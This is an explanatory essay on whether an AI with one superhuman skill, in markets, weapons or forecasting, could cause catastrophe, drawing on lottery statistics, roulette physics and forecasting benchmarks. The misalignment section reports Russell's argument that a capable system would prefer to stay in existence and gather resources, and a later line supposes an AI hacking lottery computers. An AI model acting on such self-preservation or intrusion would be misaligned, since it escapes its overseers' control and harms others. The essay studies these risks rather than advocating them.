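# Could AI beat financial markets and design weapons people cannot understand, and what would that mean for catastrophic risk?

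## The 2014 warning and the claims inside it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build computer systems that do things for which people need intelligence, such as learning, planning or making decisions. Some people who study AI worry that it could end in catastrophe. To explain why, they often give examples of what a machine might one day do better than any human, such as making money on financial markets or inventing weapons.

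Both claims appear in one sentence of *Stephen Hawking* (2014), a newspaper article whose long headline begins with Hawking's name. Hawking, a physicist at Cambridge, wrote it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, both physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The Independent, a British newspaper, printed it on 1 May 2014. The Huffington Post ran almost the same piece. The text is slightly older than the Independent's version, since a blogger quoted the passage on 22 April in *We should take Skynet seriously*.

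*Transcendence*, a science-fiction film about AI, prompted the warning because the four authors feared the film would tempt people to dismiss the whole subject as fiction. Looking beyond the self-driving cars and digital assistants of the day, they wrote that one can imagine AI "outsmarting financial markets" and "developing weapons we cannot even understand". They also imagined it becoming a better inventor than any scientist and a better manipulator than any politician.

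"One can imagine" is a claim about what is possible, and the authors never argue for it. Just before it, they give two reasons to expect very capable machines. No physical law stops matter from computing better than a brain does, and a machine of superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. These reasons concern how intelligent a machine might become, but they don't explain how a trader would keep an advantage once competitors noticed it, or who would build a weapon from plans that no engineer could follow.

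An opinion piece of a few paragraphs could hardly have gone into that. Still, Russell himself set a standard for such warnings later the same year. As CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reports, he wrote that nobody needs a proof, "just a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". That is a low bar, and the sentence on markets and weapons does not clear it on its own. (CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark all sat on its advisory board, as the Cambridge Faculty of Philosophy (2014) mentioned in its notice of the article.)

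The technology in that sentence is the machine that comes out of the run of self-improvement, which would presumably be better than people at almost everything. Markets and weapons are only examples of what it could do. Hawking and colleagues do not make the different and bolder claim that superiority in one of these domains alone could be enough for a catastrophe. That claim matters because machines surpassed people at single tasks decades ago, so if one such ability can be enough, the danger could come before any machine is better at everything.

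### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The 2014 warning credits the idea of self-improving machines to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), based on talks he gave in 1962 and 1963, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people are. It could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

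Quotations of the passage often omit Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which the blog post *Good 1964* reproduces in full. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but nobody did.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) later put Good's reasoning into premises. He argues that if there is a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, there will soon be one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse, unless a "defeater" such as a nuclear war or deliberate prevention stops this. He concedes that the argument assumes intelligence can be measured and compared between systems, which a critic might reject.

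Claims about markets and weapons don't require a general scale of intelligence. To say that a machine trades better than people, one only has to compare returns. Good's argument also depends on one domain more than his definition suggests. He defines his machine as surpassing people at everything, but only its skill at designing machines drives the intelligence explosion. In that sense, the idea that a single ability might be decisive is half a century older than the 2014 article. Good happened to choose the one ability that a machine can use to improve that same ability. Earning a fortune on the stock exchange brings a machine no closer to designing its successor unless somebody spends the money on that.

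### What counts as narrow superhuman ability

An AI system has a narrow superhuman ability if it does better in one domain than the best people using their usual tools, whether or not it specializes in that domain. For example, a chatbot that writes mediocre poems but predicts elections better than any living forecaster would have a narrow superhuman ability.

The more familiar term "artificial narrow intelligence" is used in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) for a system that performs a single function at human level or better. In "narrow superhuman ability", the word "narrow" describes the ability rather than the system. The difference matters for today's general-purpose models, which are strong in some domains and weak in others, a profile the same paper calls "jagged". Breadth also comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts how Kasirzadeh and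 Gabriel criticised a well-known scale by Morris and colleagues for sorting every system into "narrow" or "general", and proposed five levels of generality instead.

Chess is the clear case. IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion Garry Kasparov by 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch by 3½–2½ in 1997. One close match is weak evidence that computers play better than people, especially since some people thought the conditions had favoured the computer. Three more matches between people and programs, in 2002 and 2003, were drawn. Programs on ordinary desktop computers then won decisively in 2005, and again in 2006 against the world champion Vladimir Kramnik. There has been no major match since. A program that runs on a mobile phone and can only play chess can now beat the strongest human players.

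Few domains show as clearly as chess whether a machine is superhuman, because chess has fixed rules, every game ends in a result, and the two sides meet directly. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) points out that "superhuman" is less clear in non-zero-sum games, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. Its definition relies partly on human experts to judge whether the machine's strategy is below average. It would be hard to define superhuman performance in a negotiation between governments for the same reason.

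The words "using their usual tools" also need care, because the human standard rises as human tools improve. After his defeat Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which each human player consults a chess program during the game. Such a player can simply play the program's moves, so the program no longer outperforms him. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that people could match a superintelligent machine at any task by first building one and then asking it. They therefore fix the date of the human tools. To count as superintelligent, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. For a single domain, it is enough to allow the tools its best practitioners normally use. Tournament grandmasters play without computers, but professional traders use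 several, along with expensive data and statistical models, so beating a trader who lacks these tools proves very little.

Beating an average person proves even less. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) summarises the scale by Morris and colleagues, which calls a system competent if it outperforms more than 50% of people at a task, expert above 90%, virtuoso above 99%, and superhuman if it outperforms everyone. Only the top level corresponds to narrow superhuman ability, and people who use the scale disagree about which systems reach it. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* rates AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, as superhuman. The version of the scale in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) puts AlphaGo one level lower, with Deep Blue, and puts later programs such as AlphaZero and the chess engine Stockfish at the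 top level.

Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a machine that merely runs faster is not more intelligent. A program that writes an ordinary analyst's report in a minute for a few cents may change an industry without producing a better report. Speed counts as better performance only when time is part of the score, as in a race to trade on a public announcement. Speed can also do damage when the machine's judgement is no better than a person's. According to the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018), Hawking asked in his last book what would happen if something like the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in US share prices, happened with weapons.

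General superhuman ability is the other extreme. Genewein and colleagues use the term artificial superintelligence only for a system that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. This excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They add that even a superintelligence would not be omnipotent and might be unable to cure ageing or rearrange matter at will.

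### Misuse and misalignment

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm so severe that a society, or humanity as a whole, might not recover. Examples include millions of deaths, the lasting collapse of governments and, at the extreme, human extinction. Writers set different minimum thresholds, but an ordinary recession or a bankrupt investment fund falls well below all of them.

AI could contribute to such harm through misuse or misalignment. In misuse, a person directs the harm and the system does what that person wants. In misalignment, the system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. The 2014 article makes the same distinction without using these terms. According to the article, the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control it.

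Russell gave the argument for misalignment more fully in a contribution to the online forum Edge. He wrote that being better at making decisions "is not the same as making better decisions". A machine may have an accurate model of the world and an excellent method for reaching its goal, and still act disastrously if the goal is wrong. His example is a machine whose only goal is to maximise the number of paper clips. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* sets out his second step, that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and to acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal.

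These routes require very different abilities from a machine that is superior in only one domain. Misuse requires only a tool, because a person supplies the motive and the plan and does everything the machine cannot. A misaligned machine would have to act in the world by itself, which takes skills outside its domain. A chess program with strange aims, for example, could only change how it plays chess.

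### The argument in four premises

The argument that one superhuman ability could be enough needs four premises:

1. A machine can surpass the best people in the domain.
2. The domain has enough headroom for the gap to be large.
3. Someone, or the machine itself, can convert the gap into power outside the domain.
4. Others cannot copy the advantage or counter it in time.

If all four claims hold, whoever or whatever directs the machine gains power that nobody else can check. A catastrophe would still require a harmful use of that power, either because people misuse the machine or because the machine is misaligned.

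Headroom is the distance between the best human performance in a domain and the best performance possible. Noughts and crosses has none, because any attentive adult can force a draw and no machine can do better against a careful opponent. Chess turned out to have a great deal, although nobody could have measured it before chess programs existed, and nobody knows how much remains. The physics in the 2014 article helps least with estimating headroom. Matter can very probably compute better than brains do, and Chalmers too thinks it unlikely that human processing is near the physical limit, but this doesn't show how much a given task rewards better thinking.

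*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists limited headroom among the gaps in the usual argument that AI threatens human existence. A reply to Grace, in the discussion of *A. Contra "superhuman AI systems will be 'goal-directed'"*, compares this objection to the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy holds a fixed amount of work. The comparison has some force for AI as a whole, since capable machines could find new things to be good at, but much less for a single domain with a fixed goal, where the best possible score does not change.

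Conversion means turning an advantage in one domain into money, force or control outside it. Intelligence alone does not produce it. The blog essay *the singularity overview and framework* (2012) notes that a very intelligent being could conceivably have no power, if power is the capacity to act in the real world. The best chess programs are a real example, since they play far better than any human but have no influence outside chess.

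They also show how copying can erase a lead. Anyone with a phone can have a program that beats the world champion, so owning one gives nobody an edge. Some sceptics expect a similar pattern in other domains, with people and their tools keeping pace with the machines. The reply to Grace says that machines will also use tools and will invent new ones. Who is right in a given domain depends largely on how long the leader stays ahead and how much it can do in that time.

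Because the argument needs all four premises, moderate doubt about each one leaves greater doubt about the whole. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it hold, the chance that all four are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. At 50% each, it is about 6%. These figures are invented and describe only one domain. A defender can fairly answer that there are many domains and the argument has to succeed in just one.

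### Why lotteries, markets and weapons

A fair lottery has no headroom, because no reasoning from the available information can make the draw more predictable. Even the most intelligent machine imaginable would pick the winning numbers no more often than a child. The lottery is therefore a counterexample to the intuition that more intelligence always brings more success.

Markets are harder to judge. Prices depend on harvests, elections, company profits and other things that some people know more about than others, so a trader who reasons better may well profit. But buying an underpriced share pushes its price up, which reduces the profit on further purchases. Rivals also see the price move and may work out why. Converting the winnings looks easy at first, because they are already money.

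Weapons lead to power even more directly, because they supply force. The obstacles are physical. Someone has to find the materials and build the weapon before a design can harm anyone, and the laws of physics limit what any device can do, however clever its designer. Reasoning alone also cannot establish whether a new weapon works. Someone has to test it, and tests take time, often fail, and may be visible to the people the weapon threatens.

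## What statistical reasoning can and cannot do with lotteries

A fair lottery leaves no room for better prediction because every combination is equally likely and the draws are independent, so the result of one does not change the probabilities in the next. If a machine draws 6 balls from 49 without putting any back, there are 13,983,816 possible sets, and each ticket has one chance in 13,983,816 of winning the jackpot. The set 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is as likely to come up as any other, even the week after it has won.

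Many players nonetheless search past results for "hot" or "overdue" numbers. In 2000, ball 17 did not appear for 72 consecutive draws of the UK National Lottery, which then had these rules. *Is the Lottery biased?*, by Cambridge statisticians at Understanding Uncertainty, puts the probability of a gap that long at about 1 in 12,000 if somebody had chosen that gap in advance. But nobody had, and it was the longest of 7,440 gaps in 1,240 draws. In simulations of the same number of draws, a fair machine produced a gap at least that long 42% of the time.

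The uncertainty about a fair lottery draw is irreducible, meaning that no reasoning from the available information can remove it. Uncertainty due to ignorance can be removed, because the missing information exists and somebody could get it. If a woman tosses a coin and covers it with her hand, a bystander does not know how it landed, but the woman can look. What information is available also depends on timing. Shops stop selling lottery tickets before the machine starts, so nobody can measure the balls' motion before buying one, even if the balls' starting positions and the air currents in the machine determine the result.

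### Chatbots and winning numbers

News stories regularly suggest that chatbots can pick winning numbers anyway. Tammy Carvey, from Michigan, won $100,000 in the US Powerball lottery in September 2025 with numbers from ChatGPT, according to La Nación's *Mujer elige números con ayuda de ChatGPT y gana la lotería*. She matched four of the five main numbers and the extra Powerball number. As Journal du Net's *Peut-on gagner au Loto grâce à ChatGPT ?* points out, the chatbot had only produced a random set that fitted the rules.

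The number of people who try is enough to explain such wins. Powerball players choose 5 numbers from 69 and one from 26, so a ticket has one chance in 913,129 of winning Carvey's prize, which an optional extra then doubled. Nobody has published how many people play a chatbot's numbers. If 100,000 people played them in each of the three weekly draws, one would win that prize about every three weeks, and the others would rarely make the news. In one exception, interez.sk's *Stavila som v lotérii čísla, ktoré mi poradil ChatGPT*, a reporter bet €1.50 on a Slovak game, matched 6 of her 11 numbers and won nothing.

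Some of the stories may not be true. Jang (2026), in *Won 1 billion won after picking lottery numbers with AI*, reports that a man in Xi'an supposedly won 5.08 million yuan after an AI system narrowed down his choices, but nobody has verified his identity or the win. China Sports Lottery says that AI picks have no better odds than automatic ones. By contrast, Life.ru's *Нейросеть ошиблась на четыре миллиона* (2026) reports that a Russian woman won four million roubles after a chatbot predicted that she would fail. A forecast that a given ticket will not win a large prize is almost always right, though the headline treats this one as the chatbot's mistake.

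A proper test would record a chatbot's picks before each draw and include every pick in the results. Over 1,000 draws of a 6-from-49 game, one ticket per draw should match about 735 balls in total by luck. A chatbot with any ability to predict draws would have to beat that figure by more than chance can explain.

### A slightly biased machine

No physical machine is perfectly fair, so past draws could in principle reveal a ball that comes up too often. Suppose a player suspects one ball before looking at any results, and that ball really appears 10% more often than it should. On a fair machine, it would appear in a fraction p = 6/49 of draws, so its count after D draws would have an expected value of Dp and a variance of Dp(1 − p). The square root of the variance is the standard error, which measures how far luck typically moves the count.

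The bias adds 0.1Dp appearances. A common rule is to take an excess seriously once it reaches two standard errors, which requires

0.1Dp = 2√(Dp(1 − p)), so D = 400(1 − p)/p ≈ 2,900 draws.

At two draws a week, that takes about 28 years. Even then, the player has only about a 50% chance of detecting the bias, because the count falls below its expected value about half the time. Detection is harder for a player who doesn't suspect a particular ball in advance, because even on a fair machine about one of the 49 balls will exceed its expected count by two standard errors.

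The reward would be small. If each of the six balls on a ticket were 10% more likely to be drawn than in a fair lottery, the chance of the jackpot would rise by a factor of about 1.8 (1.1⁶), to roughly 1 in 7.9 million. In a lottery that pays out half of its takings, a £1 ticket returns 50p on average. Multiplying that by 1.8 gives 90p, which is still less than the ticket costs.

Real lottery draws have passed statisticians' tests for randomness. In *The Statistics of the National Lottery*, Haigh (1997) found the first 96 British draws consistent with chance, and Understanding Uncertainty found the same for 24 successive groups of 50 draws. The largest recent check, *Auditing Combinatorial Randomness from Finite Transcripts* (Alpay and Sarıoglu, 2026), found no significant bias in 1,956 draws of EuroMillions, a European lottery that draws 5 main numbers from 50.

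Passing statistical tests doesn't prove that a lottery is fair. Alpay and Sarıoglu simulated a faulty machine that, in 4% of draws, delivered one of ten fixed blocks of five numbers. Each number still came up equally often, so counting single numbers didn't reveal the fault. A test that counted pairs detected it 64% of the time with 1,956 draws and 99.9% of the time with 5,000. The pair test works because it is designed to detect a particular kind of fault. A test for every possible fault would need a number of draws that grows with the square root of the number of combinations, and no lottery has held enough draws for that.

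This limit comes from the amount of information in the record, so it applies to every method, however much computing power it uses. A real lottery could have a small irregularity that no machine would ever find in past results. But a player with only those results could not profit from it either, because identifying which combinations are favoured takes even more data than detecting that some are.

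### Sharing less and buying at the right time

Statistical reasoning can still improve what a ticket is worth. When several tickets win the jackpot, they usually split it, so unpopular numbers pay more on average when they win, although they win no more often. Players who take their numbers from a common source risk splitting a jackpot more ways. According to Betkyo's *The 2005 fortune cookie Powerball explained*, a blog post from an online casino, 110 Powerball tickets won second prize in March 2005, where three to five would have been normal, because people had copied five correct numbers from fortune cookies. Second prizes were fixed sums, so the lottery bore the cost, but if the sixth number had also been right, those players would have had to share one jackpot. A chatbot that gave many users similar numbers would create the same problem. Avoiding popular numbers can bring only a modest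 gain, however, because terminals choose numbers at random for most players.

A player with enough money can exploit the crowd's duplicated picks more directly. *A Method for Winning at Lotteries* (2018) uses a toy lottery with 1,000 numbers, $1 tickets and an operator who keeps nothing. Suppose other people buy 1,000 tickets at random. Some choose the same numbers, which leaves about 37% of the numbers without a ticket. A syndicate then buys one ticket on every number, bringing the pool to $2,000. It always holds a winning ticket, and 37% of the time it shares the prize with nobody. On average it gets back about $1,264 for its $1,000, a profit of about 26%. That profit falls to about 19% if the crowd bets $5,000 and 10% if it bets $10,000.

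Real lotteries keep a large part of the takings, so buying every combination makes sense only after the jackpot has grown over several draws without a winner. According to *Winning the Lotto by the Melbourne Method* (Polster and Ross, 2011), Stefan Mandel, a Romanian-born Australian, had already won thirteen jackpots when his syndicate took on the Virginia lottery in 1992. Virginia's game drew 6 numbers from 44, which gives 7,059,052 combinations. The state allowed unlimited purchases and let buyers print their own tickets, according to The Hustle's *The man who won the lottery 14 times*. Huang and Suo (1992), in *COULD THIS BE LOTTO'S WINNER?*, put the money raised at $7.6 million, enough to buy every combination at a dollar each. The syndicate apparently used a laser printer to mark millions of play slips and sent out dozens of trained agents to buy the tickets, as the Roanoke Times reported.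 On 15 February it held the only winning ticket for a $27 million jackpot.

The scheme was riskier than that result suggests. The lottery paid the jackpot in instalments over 20 years, and Huang (1992) put the ticket's value in a quick sale at $14 million. If one other player had held the same numbers, the syndicate's half would have been worth about $7 million, roughly what it had spent on tickets. The trustees could not sell the ticket, so the 2,500 investors could expect only about $400 a year each. Mandel's own company had made $1.7 million since 1989. He claimed in a promotional video that copying him would take at least five years, but a lottery could stop him much sooner by restricting bulk purchases.

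### Cash WinFall

The Massachusetts State Lottery accidentally offered a more reliable profit with Cash WinFall, a game with $2 tickets that it introduced in 2004. The lottery capped the jackpot at $2 million. When it reached the cap and nobody won it, the money "rolled down" into the smaller prizes. A ticket with five of the six numbers normally paid $4,000 but could pay more than $40,000 in a roll-down.

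A few betting syndicates noticed that tickets were then worth more than they cost. The state's Inspector General, Gregory Sullivan, found that the syndicates had spent $40 million over seven years and won an estimated $48 million, according to *Lottery officials knew about Cash WinFall's flaws* (2012) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. A syndicate that spent at least $600,000 on tickets for a roll-down had an excellent chance of making a 15% to 20% profit.

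James Harvey, an MIT student, needed only a few days in 2005 to find an advantage in the lottery, but his group spent seven years exploiting it. The Tech's *Inspector General's Report on 'MIT Group'* (2012) describes how the group filled in betting slips by hand, because the rules barred computer-generated ones, and searched for shops willing to spend hours processing them. Humid weather jammed the ticket machines. The group bet $17 million to $18 million, and Inspector General Sullivan estimated its profit at $3.5 million or more before tax, assuming a return of at least 20%. A far better mathematician than Harvey would have found much the same advantage and had to do the same manual work.

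His group found one further improvement. In August 2010 it bought 700,000 tickets, enough to push the jackpot to $2 million and cause a roll-down on its own. Other players did not know a roll-down was coming, and the group cashed in 860 of the 983 winning tickets worth $600 or more.

Sullivan concluded that the lottery had known about the syndicates since 2005. It had little reason to stop them, because their bets brought in revenue. After the Boston Globe exposed them in 2011, the lottery halved each terminal's daily betting limit to $2,500 and suspended the licences of shops that had helped them, which ended the syndicate betting, according to the Massachusetts Office of the State Treasurer's *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General*. Together, the syndicates had made about $8 million from the game over seven years.

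### Scratch cards and an inside job

A scratch card's result is fixed before anyone buys it, so the buyer is uncertain because they lack information. *Cracking the Scratch Lottery Code* (Lehrer, 2011) recounts how Mohan Srivastava, a geological statistician in Toronto, discovered in June 2003 that the results of one such game could be predicted from unscratched cards. Techdirt's *Reverse Engineering Lottery Scratch Tickets For Profit (But Not Fame)* explains that a lottery cannot print numbers purely at random because it has to control how many cards win. On these cards, the visible numbers contained traces of how a computer program had arranged the hidden ones, and Srivastava learned to pick out a winning card 90% of the time without scratching it.

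He decided that exploiting the flaw would pay less than his consulting work and reported it to the Ontario lottery, which withdrew the game a day later, according to Gizmodo. Good reasoning gave him an advantage over ordinary players. A machine that could examine thousands of card designs might find more such flaws, but each would give an advantage only until the lottery learned of it.

Eddie Tipton, director of security for the Multi-State Lottery Association, tampered with the random number generators in computers he supplied to several American states, which allowed him to predict winning numbers. The Gazette (2017) calls it the largest lottery fraud in US history. A $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot in 2010 led investigators to him. *Court says verdict in Iowa lottery rigging case was flawed* (Hanson, 2017) reports that the Iowa Supreme Court overturned an earlier conviction because a time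 limit had expired. Tipton then pleaded guilty to a wider charge and received up to 25 years in prison. His advantage came from his access to the computers, not from finding a pattern in the draws. An AI system could gain the same advantage by breaking into the computers, but that would take hacking skill and would not show that it could predict a fair draw.

### Roulette and the limits of physical prediction

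Casinos traditionally accept roulette bets for a while after the croupier sets the wheel and ball in motion. A player can therefore measure the motion before betting, which no lottery player can do. In 1969, the mathematician Edward Thorp described how to use such measurements. He claimed an average gain of 15% per bet on slightly tilted wheels, or 44% with a pocket-sized computer. He later revealed that he had worked with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

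Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, model the physics of the game and test the model on a casino-grade wheel. The ball circles in the outer track until friction slows it to an angular speed of √((g/r) tan α), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, r the radius of the track and α its slope. On a level wheel this speed is the same however hard the croupier throws the ball. By timing a few revolutions, a player can calculate when the ball will leave the track and which part of the wheel will then be below it. The model treats the ball's later bounces off the metal deflectors and between the pockets as random.

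Small and Tse timed the ball by hand and predicted the correct half of the wheel in 13 of 22 spins. If that success rate continued, a player would gain 18% per bet instead of losing the usual 2.7%. But 22 spins are too few to rule out luck. Small and Tse put the probability of such a result by chance at under 15%, and the probability of getting 13 or more right by chance is about 22%. Their second experiment gives stronger evidence. Across 700 spins, with a camera above the wheel, the ball landed in the predicted pocket significantly more often than expected by chance, although for 30 of the 37 pockets they found no clear difference from chance. They conclude that prediction is possible but the margin is slim, and that a casino could remove most of it with minor adjustments. A casino could also stop taking bets earlier.

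The bouncing is harder to predict because small differences in how the ball arrives grow with each collision. Systems in which small differences grow exponentially are called chaotic. If a measurement is wrong by δ at the start, the error after time t is about δe^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth. A prediction remains useful until the error reaches the largest size that the user can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time at which this happens gives the prediction horizon:

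T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, measuring ten times more precisely always extends the prediction horizon by the same amount, ln(10)/λ. If errors double every day, λ is about 0.69 per day, and each tenfold improvement adds about 3.3 days. Measuring a million times more precisely adds only about 20 days. Better reasoning can correct mistakes in the model, but once the model is right, only better measurement extends the horizon.

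The formula limits how far ahead anyone can predict a system's exact state. Averages can remain predictable for much longer, which is why a casino can forecast its yearly takings without knowing where the ball will land on any spin. Nobody has a comparable formula for elections or wars, so we have to use the records of human and machine forecasters to estimate how much better those forecasts could get.

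## How much better than people a machine could forecast world events

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They give their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), an essay in which they argue that people can keep control of AI as they have of earlier technologies.

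Narayanan and Kapoor think chess is a misleading guide to other domains. Programs beat people at chess because it rewards very fast calculation, and few real-world tasks do. In forecasting, chance is the main obstacle. Even the best possible forecaster would often be wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor call this forecaster's error "irreducible error". They believe it is large and that trained people's error is already close to it.

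The second belief does not follow from the first. For example, a roulette ball bounces almost at random, but a player who times it can still do better than one who guesses. Whether machines could forecast better than people depends on how close people already are to the best possible accuracy, which Narayanan and Kapoor make a prediction about but do not measure.

### The Brier score

Researchers often grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance to a candidate who wins and a 20% chance to a ceasefire that doesn't happen. Her errors are 0.3 and 0.2, which square to 0.09 and 0.04, so her Brier score is their average, 0.065. Lower is better, and anyone can score 0.25 by answering 50% to every question.

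The score also shows what irreducible error means. If the available information supports a probability p and somebody forecasts q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

No forecaster can reduce the first term, which comes from the event's unpredictability. The second term measures the forecaster's error. If p is 70%, the best possible forecast scores 0.21 on average, and a forecast of 60% scores 0.22.

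Nobody can observe p for an election, so we can't tell from a score of 0.22 how much a better forecaster could lower it. Comparing two forecasters is easier but takes many questions. In this example, the better forecaster leads by 0.01 per question on average, while luck typically moves the difference on a single question by about 0.09. The expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 340 independent questions.

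### Sport, films and simple models

Prediction markets offer one reason to think that forecasters soon run into a limit. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. If a contract pays a dollar, a price of 92 cents implies a probability of 92%. Traders have money at stake and can use any information they like, so one might expect market prices to forecast events much better than a simple formula does.

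*Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) found that prediction markets barely outperformed simple formulas. For American football, the formula started from the 58% of games that home teams win and added half the difference between the two teams' recent winning percentages. If the home team had won 75% of its last 16 games and the visitors 50%, the formula gave the home team a 70.5% chance of winning. It used no other information about the game, such as injuries or weather.

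Goel and colleagues measured errors with the root mean squared error, which for yes-or-no events is the square root of the Brier score. For the final points difference, the Las Vegas betting market had an error of 13.3 points and the formula 13.7, a difference of 3%. A cruder formula that used only home advantage had an error of 14.5. In almost 20,000 baseball games, the market and the formula had the same error to two decimal places. For the opening-weekend revenue of 97 films, a prediction market was only 6% better than a model that used the number of cinema screens and web searches for each film.

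Goel and colleagues concluded that two or three facts provide nearly all the predictive power in sport and films, and that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction". But the study doesn't show whether the methods had similar errors because they were near the limit or because they were missing the same information. It also included no geopolitical events. The researchers chose sport and films because these provide many outcomes to check. They do mention earlier research in which statistical models predicted political events better than individual experts.

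### Alexander's reply

In 2026 Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, used it to argue that AI forecasters may plateau at about human level. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that August in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become far better than the best human forecasters.

Alexander objects that organisers deliberately make sport hard to predict. Nobody would watch "heightball", an imaginary game in which the tallest player always wins. Real leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams equal, so even a much better forecaster would gain little.

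Goel and colleagues had anticipated this and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the Las Vegas market's error was still only slightly smaller than the formula's, at 13.2 points against 13.5. Alexander isn't persuaded, because forecasters do far better on geopolitics. Professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus improve on a constant answer of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for the sports markets. This shows that geopolitical questions are more predictable than football games, partly because some are very easy (such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month), but not that anyone could beat the professionals.

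Alexander also argues that a small percentage can hide a real gain. Knowing which teams were playing and how good they were reduced the football error by 0.8 points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4. That is half the size of the first reduction, which sounds more impressive than 3%. The film results fit his argument less well. The two simple facts reduced the error from 1.90 to 0.69 on a logarithmic scale, and the market reduced it only to 0.65. Alexander answers that the simple model already separated blockbusters from obscure independent films, so any further gain was bound to look small.

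There is better evidence that skill matters in forecasting. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. According to the Hindustan Times, the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. This suggests that regular forecasters were not near the limit of possible accuracy.

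Alexander uses a scale based on Metaculus scores to estimate how much better AI could get at forecasting. The average person scores about 0, professional forecasters about 35, an elite team called Samotsvety 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster 100. He then assumes the best possible AI will improve on people by as much as some earlier advance improved on what came before it.

| Assumed size of the improvement | AI's score | AI's average forecast for an event that will happen, if the market says 50% |
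|---|---|---|
| As large as the step from simple models to prediction markets | 56 | 54% |
| As large as the step from professional forecasters to Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| As large as the gap between the best human chess and the best possible chess | 85 | 62% |

These figures are very speculative. Alexander calls the calculations napkin maths and admits that they relied increasingly on AI. The Samotsvety comparison uses the team's own account of its record, which he describes as something of an advertisement. For chess, he guesses that the best players are three pawns short of perfect play and converts that gap into forecasting points, but a gap in chess skill is not evidence of how predictable wars are. All three figures also depend on the disputed assumption that another large improvement is possible.

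Even if he is right, the improvement would be modest in absolute terms. If a well-calibrated forecaster, whose 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time, gave an average probability of 62% to the outcomes that occurred, its Brier score on such questions would be about 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the market. That would be valuable to anyone making many decisions, but the forecaster would still be far from certain about what will happen.

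### AI systems against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and others from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

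The institute tested this by calculating how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if an AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This probability, the p-value, was 0.41 for the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they call a difference real. A higher p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equally accurate, since a small or noisy test can easily miss a difference.

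Cassi AI's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions, which no identified AI system had done before. These questions often require judgement about one-off events, whereas AI systems may have an advantage on the data questions because they can look up large amounts of data. The institute said the results were more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI beating them.

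However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. It uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions, and acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but does not seem to have published the results yet.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, and randomised trials have found that teams forecast better than individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the dispute, but its objection is directly relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is mainly about teams.

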